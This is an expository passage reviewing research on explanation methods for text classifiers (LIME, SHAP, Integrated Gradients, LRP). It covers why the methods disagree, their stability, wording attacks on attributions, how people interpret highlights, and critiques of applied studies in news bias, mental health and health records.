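Knowing why the methods disagree would be a better basis for choosing between them. Leave-one-out and Shapley values differ on the toy classifier, even though both are exact, because they measure different effects. Krishna and colleagues found the same kind of split on COMPAS records, which have seven features. The plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This happened even for logistic regression, where approximation error can't be the cause because the gradient ranks features by coefficient and gradient times input ranks them by contribution.

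Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That holds for leave-one-out and Shapley values, but some disagreement comes from error. LIME may have used too few altered copies of the text, or an analyst may have averaged BERT's gradients and so ranked words by rounding error. Increasing the number of samples helps to separate sampling noise from differences in definition, because only the noise shrinks. Krishna and colleagues ran the sampling methods until the weights settled or with far more samples than earlier work recommended, so noise probably explains little of the disagreement they found.

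### Word classes, spans and the choice of k

Some disagreement between methods follows a grammatical pattern. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) compares the top four tokens from six methods applied to a DistilBERT classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Punctuation marks made up about 10% of these tokens for Integrated Gradients, gradient times input and a combination of the two, a higher share than for the other methods. In phrases such as "the ships", the plain gradient put the noun in its top four 99% of the time. In nearly half of those cases, gradient times input put the article in its top four.

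Two methods that pick "the" and "ships" disagree about tokens but point to the same phrase. Kamp and colleagues therefore also counted agreement by span, a short phrase such as a noun or verb phrase. A method selects a span if it selects at least one of its tokens. On their scale, 0.5 means that two methods share nothing and 1 means that they share everything:

| | Tokens | Spans |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between methods | 0.61 | 0.69 |
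| Random selection, four tokens per text | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Shuffled weights, same selection rule as the methods | 0.56–0.60 | 0.64–0.69 |

Of the tokens selected by either method, 22% were selected by both, compared with 38% of the spans. Spans also beat chance by a wider margin when chance is measured with random lists of four tokens. Those lists are too weak a baseline for the first row, where k varies from text to text. There, a token counts as important if its weight is above the text's average and higher than both neighbors' weights, a rule that selects 7.3 tokens on average for Integrated Gradients. The last row applies the same rule to shuffled weights, and against this baseline spans have almost no advantage over tokens. The methods do sometimes pick different words from the same phrase, but much of the higher agreement on spans seems to come from selecting a larger share of the text.

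Leaving negative weights out of the average shortened the lists to between 3.3 and 4.6 tokens. Every method then agreed more with the other methods than with its own shuffled weights, for both tokens and spans.

A fixed k does not suit every text. Four words are too many when one word decides the label and too few when a dozen are relevant. A large k also inflates feature agreement. Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features for COMPAS, where random rankings would score 0.71 on average. Agreement figures are therefore hard to interpret without k, the text length and the score expected from random rankings.

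### Repeated runs

LIME can also produce different rankings when run twice on the same text and model, because it draws its altered copies of the text at random. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on newsgroup posts. For one post about encryption, it selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time, but for a post about religion, the selected words could vary between runs.

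In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) measured the stability of LIME's explanations on three BERT-type classifiers. When they reran LIME with 4,500 altered copies of each film review, without changing the review or the classifier, about 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five. Explanations were less stable for longer texts. Those made with other sample sizes were on average 84% similar to those made with LIME's default of 5,000 copies for descriptions of symptoms (29 tokens on average), and 72% similar for film reviews (230 tokens on average).

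*S-LIME* (2021) attributes the instability of LIME's rankings to the randomly altered copies of the input and to the lasso, which can select irrelevant features. It uses a statistical test to choose how many copies are needed for a stable selection. This removes noise, but with a poor kernel or an unsuitable placeholder for removed words, LIME still converges on the same misleading ranking.

### Models that predict alike

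Deterministic methods such as LRP always give the same weights for the same model and text, so any variation between training runs must come from the models. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues trained CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, to distinguish opinion pieces from news. They changed only the random seed, which controls such things as the order of the training texts. LRP's explanations varied even between models with statistically equal accuracy, on articles that all the models labelled the same way. A logistic regression on linguistic features had only one solution, so its explanations never changed, but it was slightly less accurate.

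In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained 200 models per task to find out when training randomness changes explanations. They measured stability by correlating each model's explanation with the average explanation of the others. Stability was almost perfect when one class always contained "John" and the other always contained "James". When a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the score for that class fell to about 0.7. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can't give weight to a missing name, so it spreads the weight over words that matter little.

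A correlation of 0.7 between one model's attributions and the average over many models somewhat overstates how consistent the explanations are, because the average contains little noise. If the models vary independently around a common pattern, the correlation between two single models is roughly the square of that score, or about 0.5. The lower figure is more relevant to most users, who have only one trained model.

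Agreement also depends on the type of model. Across 24 datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found that explanations of models with identical predictions agreed strongly when the models were of the same type, but much less when one was tree-based and the other linear. Neither result means that the explanations are wrong, because the models may rely on different words, with one using "null" and the other "void".

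### Small changes in wording

Attackers can exploit instability by rewording a text to change its explanation but not its predicted label. Burger and colleagues' program replaces up to about a tenth of the words with others close in meaning, without changing the top-ranked words. In a description of symptoms, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" from third to eleventh place, while the predicted disease stayed the same.

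On film reviews, the attack kept 72% to 75% of the top five words in the top five. Rerunning LIME without an attack kept about 83%, so more than half of the turnover would have occurred anyway. The attack had a clearer effect on positions, roughly doubling how far the top words moved in the ranking. The altered reviews also read less naturally. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, was about twice that of the originals.

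In *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) attacked attributions from gradients, Integrated Gradients and attention by replacing words with fluent alternatives suggested by a language model. In one example, changing "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key" left the model's confidence in its predicted label at 95% or more, but the old and new weights had a correlation of −0.05. With so few tokens, a single weight can change the correlation a lot, and one of the tokens is the replaced word itself.

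Ivankay and colleagues treat such cases as violations of Jacovi and Goldberg's criterion that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. But a faithful explanation sometimes has to change even when the output doesn't. If either "great" or "superb" is enough for a positive prediction, leave-one-out gives "great" a weight of 0 in a review that contains both. Replacing "superb" with "fine", which the classifier ignores, leaves the logit the same but raises the weight of "great" to 1, because the prediction now depends entirely on that word.

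### An unstable explainer or an unstable model

Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to determine whether unstable rankings come from the model or the explanation method, using LIME and two Shapley estimators. They added noise either to the word embeddings, which affects the model, or to the output probabilities, which affects only the explanation method. The rankings changed more as the noise in the embeddings increased, but noise in the probabilities hardly changed them. They conclude that the model is the more likely source of instability.

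The second result may be less informative if all the altered copies of a text get the same noise. Each probability P then becomes (P + ε)/(1 + s), where ε is the noise for the explained class and s is the total noise over all classes. This multiplies every word's weight by the same factor, so the order by magnitude can't change. Drawing noise separately for each copy would be a harder test.

Repeating the explanation on an unchanged model and text measures the explainer's noise more directly. When a change in wording lowers the rank of a word such as "joint", one can delete that word from both versions and compare how far the logit drops. If the drops are equal, the word's fall in the ranking doesn't reflect a change in how much the classifier depends on it. If they differ, the model's behavior has changed, and at least some of the new ranking may be correct.

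### What agreement proves

Agreement between methods is limited evidence that a ranking is correct, because their errors are not always independent. Many methods share a design, as LIME and KernelSHAP do, or a weakness, as gradient times input and zero-baseline Integrated Gradients do on BERT. The result of a majority vote therefore depends on which methods the analyst includes. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's study, the rankings also agreed more with each other than with the measured effects of the features.

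A method's disagreement with the majority may still be a warning sign. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on random token sequences with random labels. Because the models had nothing to learn, a fair method should rank every position first about equally often. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the others also spread its top ranks least evenly across positions. This was usually the plain gradient, which strongly favored certain positions.

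The pattern partly follows from arithmetic, because if most methods are close to an even spread, any method far from that spread will also be far from them. It also doesn't guard against a bias that most methods share. The outlier changes between settings. In the 2024 study of word classes, the plain gradient agreed with LIME and SHAP, and Integrated Gradients was one of the outliers. An unusual ranking is therefore a reason to investigate a method, for example with a planted cue, but not enough reason to reject it.

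### Averaging methods and training for consensus

Several researchers have proposed combining the weights from different methods into one score. Averaging repeated LIME runs works well against noise because it brings the result closer to what LIME would return with unlimited samples. Averaging methods that define the weights differently is harder to justify. For the toy classifier, the mean of the leave-one-out and Shapley weights is 2.25 for "not", 2 for "fun" and 0.25 for "bad". The 0.25 is neither the effect of deleting "bad" nor its average effect when added, and the three weights sum to 4.5 instead of 3. A more cautious summary would rank one word above another only where the methods agree. In this example, "not" and "fun" would be tied above "bad", with a note that the methods disagree on the sign of "bad".

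In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) train models with an added penalty for low correlation between plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose for methods outside the training objective, from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME. On another dataset, the penalty reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

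Adding random features to the data tested whether consensus training had made the explanations meaningless. These features appeared in LIME's top five in 9.1% of cases after consensus training and 11.8% after ordinary training. This is reassuring about irrelevant features, but it doesn't show that the relevant ones are in the right order. Consensus training also doesn't help an auditor, who has to explain the model already in use.

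The consensus training experiments used small networks and tables with six or seven features, so text classifiers could lose more accuracy. The training made the networks closer to linear, but they stayed more accurate than linear models, and making them more linear in another way didn't improve agreement between explanation methods. Leave-one-out and Shapley values give the same weights on every text for an additive classifier that computes 1.5·not − 0.5·bad + 2·fun. But this classifier adds 1.5 points for "not" whether or not "bad" is present, so it can't represent negation.

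## How people read the rankings and how they are used

People can misread even a faithful ranking. Researchers have studied readers less often than they have run computed tests such as deletion. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence on whether explanations help users as mixed. One likely reason is that the studies set people very different tasks, from spotting a defective classifier to making their own decisions.

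### Choosing and repairing a classifier

LIME's developers ran some of the first experiments with readers in 2016, using the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. They trained one classifier on the original posts and another on a version with many of the words that wouldn't generalize removed. The first would have been chosen on held-out accuracy (94.0% against 88.6%), but it was less accurate on web pages about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%).

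Crowd workers, 100 in each condition, saw both classifiers' explanations side by side, limited to six posts and six words per post. They usually chose the better classifier, and more often with LIME than with the greedy method from the earlier tests. They also chose it more often when SP-LIME picked the posts.

In a second experiment, ten crowd workers looked at explanations of the worse classifier and marked words to delete. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each worker, leaving out the words that worker had marked. They showed each of the ten new versions to five more people and then repeated the step once more, which produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the participants had never seen those pages and weren't machine learning experts. Each round took less than four minutes on average.

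These tasks suited the method because irrelevant words such as "Posting" were easy to recognize. People would find it much harder to spot a shortcut that looks relevant. Neither experiment had a group without explanations, so the size of the benefit is unclear. A third experiment had the same limitation. In it, 27 graduate students judged an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten trusted it before seeing explanations and three afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25. Some of this change may have come from looking at the same ten pictures a second time.

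### How people judge a highlighted word

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues tested whether people read highlights as intended. They showed each of 50 crowd workers 150 review sentences, with darker red for larger weights, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence was to the classifier. The weights were random, so the color was the only information about the classifier.

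Color had by far the largest effect, shifting ratings by about ten points on the statistical model's scale. Word length, which should have had no effect, shifted them by less than one. Ratings rose with length up to about eight characters, perhaps because longer words have a larger colored area, and then fell. Words also got lower ratings in long sentences and higher ratings if they were strongly positive or negative, which suggests that people mixed in their own view of what matters. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they saw no reason why it would be important. Such a reader would underrate "a" and "the" in the beer-review classifier even if the ranking correctly put them first.

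The length effect reappeared with 25 German speakers and with 60 people who rated weights from Integrated Gradients. It disappeared when those 60 people saw the weights as bars separate from the text, but most of the other effects remained, including the effect of a word's rank within its sentence. Schuff and colleagues also tried adjusting the colors to offset the misreadings they expected. This stopped ratings from drifting over the session but replaced one length bias with another.

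How important a word seems to readers also depends on the weights of neighboring words. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 100 participants and sentences from Wikipedia. With random weights, a moderately highlighted word such as "York" seemed more important if "New" before it had a higher weight. An unrelated neighbor with a higher weight made a word seem less important. With SHAP weights, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead, so the exact pattern may not carry over to other displays. Showing one score for "New York" would avoid the problem within the phrase, but would require choosing a rule for combining the two words' weights.

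### Signed colors and plain importance

Colors that show the sign of each word's weight can help people more than colors that show only its importance. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. A linear classifier reached 86% accuracy on this task. After a short tutorial, 80 people in each of six conditions each judged 20 reviews. Without further help, they were right about 60% of the time. Highlighting the classifier's ten most important words in blue made no significant difference (p = 0.67). Coloring the same words green for genuine and red for deceptive raised accuracy to about 70%, significantly better than blue.

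The signed colors may have helped mainly by revealing the classifier's prediction, since readers can often guess the predicted label by comparing the red and green words. Showing the label as well brought no significant further gain. Participants would have done better by copying the classifier every time.

Participants also did not necessarily learn why the words mattered. "Chicago" counted as a sign of deception because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city rather than specific places. In preliminary interviews, all 12 participants who had learned from highlighted examples were confused about why words were colored the way they were, and made up reasons to help themselves remember.

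Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, gave people a different task, which was to predict the classifier's label. They used tables with five features instead of text, and compared signed weights from SHAP or LIME with a version that set all negative weights to zero. The 335 online participants were right this often:

| Data | Signed weights | Positive weights only | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
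| Forest type | 94.7% | 61.7% | 58.0% |
| Wine quality | 83.8% | 65.4% | 61.3% |
| Income | 85.8% | 80.1% | 68.4% |

The advantage of signed weights over positive ones was significant for forests and wine but not for income. Rawshan and colleagues had excluded another 165 people who failed a comprehension check, so these results apply only to people who could already read the display.

People can predict a classifier's labels accurately from signed weights without understanding much about the classifier. If the weights add up to the logit, people can work out the label by adding them. When the forest group had to predict labels without the bars, its accuracy fell to 56.6%, no better than among people who had never seen an explanation. Rawshan and colleagues report that training with explanations had a lasting benefit, but in their detailed results the benefit was significant in only one of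 six comparisons, for people who had trained on positive-only weights for wine.

Interviews with 20 students showed how people arrived at their answers. Everyone who saw signed bars added them up, at least roughly, by looking at the longest bars or counting those on each side. Positive-only weights led to more varied strategies:

- Some students recalled which label each feature had favored before, then added up the weights.
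- Others looked for earlier cases with similar values on the top-ranked features.
- A few ignored the feature values and learned patterns in the weights, for instance expecting one type of wine whenever "Vinegar Taint" outranked "Alcohol".
- Some became confused and stopped using the explanation.

CoAX is a set of cognitive models that imitate these strategies. Rawshan and colleagues used it to match the online participants to strategies. Of the sessions with positive-only weights, 37% to 39% matched the adding-up strategy, and 22% to 35% matched a strategy that ignores the explanation. These matches are uncertain. For signed weights, a generic neural network predicted people's answers better than CoAX on one of the two measures of fit.

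Dropping negative weights therefore makes a display less complete and harder to use. But signed weights may help less with long texts, because readers can't add up 200 token weights in their heads.

### Better decisions or more confidence

Highlights can improve decisions without conveying anything about the classifier. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports an earlier trial on deceptive reviews in which some participants saw words highlighted by LIME, some saw words highlighted at random, and others saw similar reviews. According to a reanalysis in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), all three reliably improved decisions. Random highlights carry no information about which words influenced the prediction, so their benefit must have another source, perhaps closer reading or more willingness to follow the classifier.

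People are also poor judges of whether highlights help them. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023), most participants in every group called the highlights helpful, but SHAP highlights did not improve the performance of those who used them.

Two studies of other kinds of explanation found similar effects. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people labeled news articles and then saw an AI's label with a written explanation. Their confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale. It rose whether or not the AI was right, and about as much with brief explanations as with detailed ones, so the label alone may have caused the increase. In *HoT* (2025), language models marked the facts in a question that their answers relied on. People checked the marked answers about 15 seconds faster and were more likely to accept them, which helps only if the answers are correct.

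### Plots in right-to-left scripts

For some languages, the usual plots aren't readable. SHAP and LIME pass their labels to a general plotting library, which may draw Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew letters in the wrong order. It may also fail to join letters that should be connected in Urdu, Arabic and Persian. The weights are still correct, but a reader can't tell which word each one belongs to.

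Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, plotted 200 words per language and used text-recognition software to read them back. The character error rate was between 0.82 and 0.98, where 0 would be a perfect copy. A common workaround, which reshapes and reorders the letters before plotting, had an even higher error rate for Urdu, 0.998, because it produces letter forms that current fonts for Urdu's usual style lack. A 2026 update to the plotting library fixed the default labels for Arabic and Persian, but it reversed the labels of anyone still using the workaround, without an error message.

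Zia and Malik offer a package that draws the labels correctly with both versions of the library, though the layout still runs from left to right. Only software read the plots, so the study doesn't show how well people understand the corrected ones.

### Rankings in applied work

Applied researchers use attributions to draw conclusions about news, patients and social media users. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (Ghosh, 2025) compares two classifiers that flag biased sentences. *An End-to-End Set Transformer for User-Level Classification of Depression and Gambling Disorder* (Bucur, Cosma and colleagues, 2022) screens people by their posts. *BiPETE* (Lee, Haedo-Cruz and colleagues, 2025) predicts alcohol and substance use disorders from diagnosis, drug and laboratory test codes in health records.

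| Study | Method | Aggregation | Treatment of sign | Test of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh | SHAP on the probability of "biased" | Tokens summed into words, then averaged over texts | Averages with and without signs | None among the listed measures |
| Bucur and colleagues | Integrated Gradients | One score per post | Signed order | No formal test, but one run used only the top posts |
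| Lee and colleagues | Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | Average per code in each outcome group, then a ratio | Codes with opposite signs in the two groups left out | None in the described methods |

In one of Ghosh's two news-bias classifiers, words had larger average attribution magnitudes in sentences it wrongly flagged than in those it rightly flagged. The second classifier showed the opposite pattern, and Ghosh suggests that its attributions better reflect how it decides. But an explanation can be faithful even when the label is wrong. If a classifier wrongly flags a sentence because of the word "dubious", a faithful explanation should give that word a large weight.

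Sentence length could also produce such a pattern, because averages over words tend to be lower in longer sentences. The second classifier's pattern is based on only 12 wrongly flagged sentences.

**Depression and gambling.** Bucur and colleagues' classifier reads 16 or 32 of a person's posts together. The posts that ranked highest in their examples described symptoms explicitly, while those with more negative scores were mostly unrelated to the illness. This is evidence of plausibility. A more informative result came from running the classifier on each person's top-ranked posts instead of the most recent ones:

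| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling, recent posts | 0.260 | 0.975 | 0.410 |
| Gambling, top-ranked posts | 0.123 | 0.988 | 0.219 |
| Depression, recent posts | 0.395 | 0.898 | 0.548 |
| Depression, top-ranked posts | 0.213 | 0.939 | 0.347 |

Precision is the share of flagged people who were in the affected group, recall is the share of the affected group that the classifier flagged, and F1 combines the two. Judging from the precision figures, false alarms in the gambling test rose from about 225 to 570 among 1,998 unaffected people.

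Bucur and colleagues had expected the selected posts to work better, but the outcome makes sense if the ranking is faithful. Selecting only the posts that most favor a positive decision makes almost anyone look more at risk. The selection did rank people by risk slightly better on some measures, such as one that covers the top 100 people. The problem may therefore lie partly in the cutoff for flagging someone, which would need to be higher for posts selected this way.

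**Health records.** Lee and colleagues averaged each code's weights separately for patients whom the model correctly predicted would develop a disorder and for those it correctly predicted would not. They divided the first average by the second and read a ratio above 1 as a sign of risk and a ratio below 1 as a sign of protection. Three invented codes show what can go wrong:

| Average weight, disorder | Average weight, no disorder | Ratio | Reading |
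|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.1 | 4 | Risk |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | Protection |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | Not used | Left out |

The first code counts as a sign of risk although it lowers the predicted risk in both groups, and the second counts as protective although it raises the predicted risk in both. The rule removes the third as inconsistent, but its effect may depend on context, as the effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" precedes it.

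Ratios also become very large when the second average is close to zero, which may be why nerve disorders of the leg have a ratio of 270 among patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. A table of high-risk indicators includes flatulence with a ratio of 0.06, which should mean low risk by the paper's rule.

Lee and colleagues note that the weights reflect the model's reasoning rather than absolute risk, but they also suggest biological or social mechanisms for many of the codes. For example, they list naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, as an indicator of low risk and relate it to the success of programs that distribute it. The ratio doesn't show whether naloxone lowered the model's prediction, so it can't support that explanation.

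The top-ranked items in these studies are leads worth checking. Ghosh could replace "dubious" with a neutral word in the flagged sentences and count how many labels change. Bucur and colleagues could remove a person's top-ranked post and see whether the classifier still flags that person. If it does, the post wasn't necessary for the decision, despite its rank. For health records, removing the naloxone code would show how the prediction changes, but testing whether the drug protects patients would require a study of patients.
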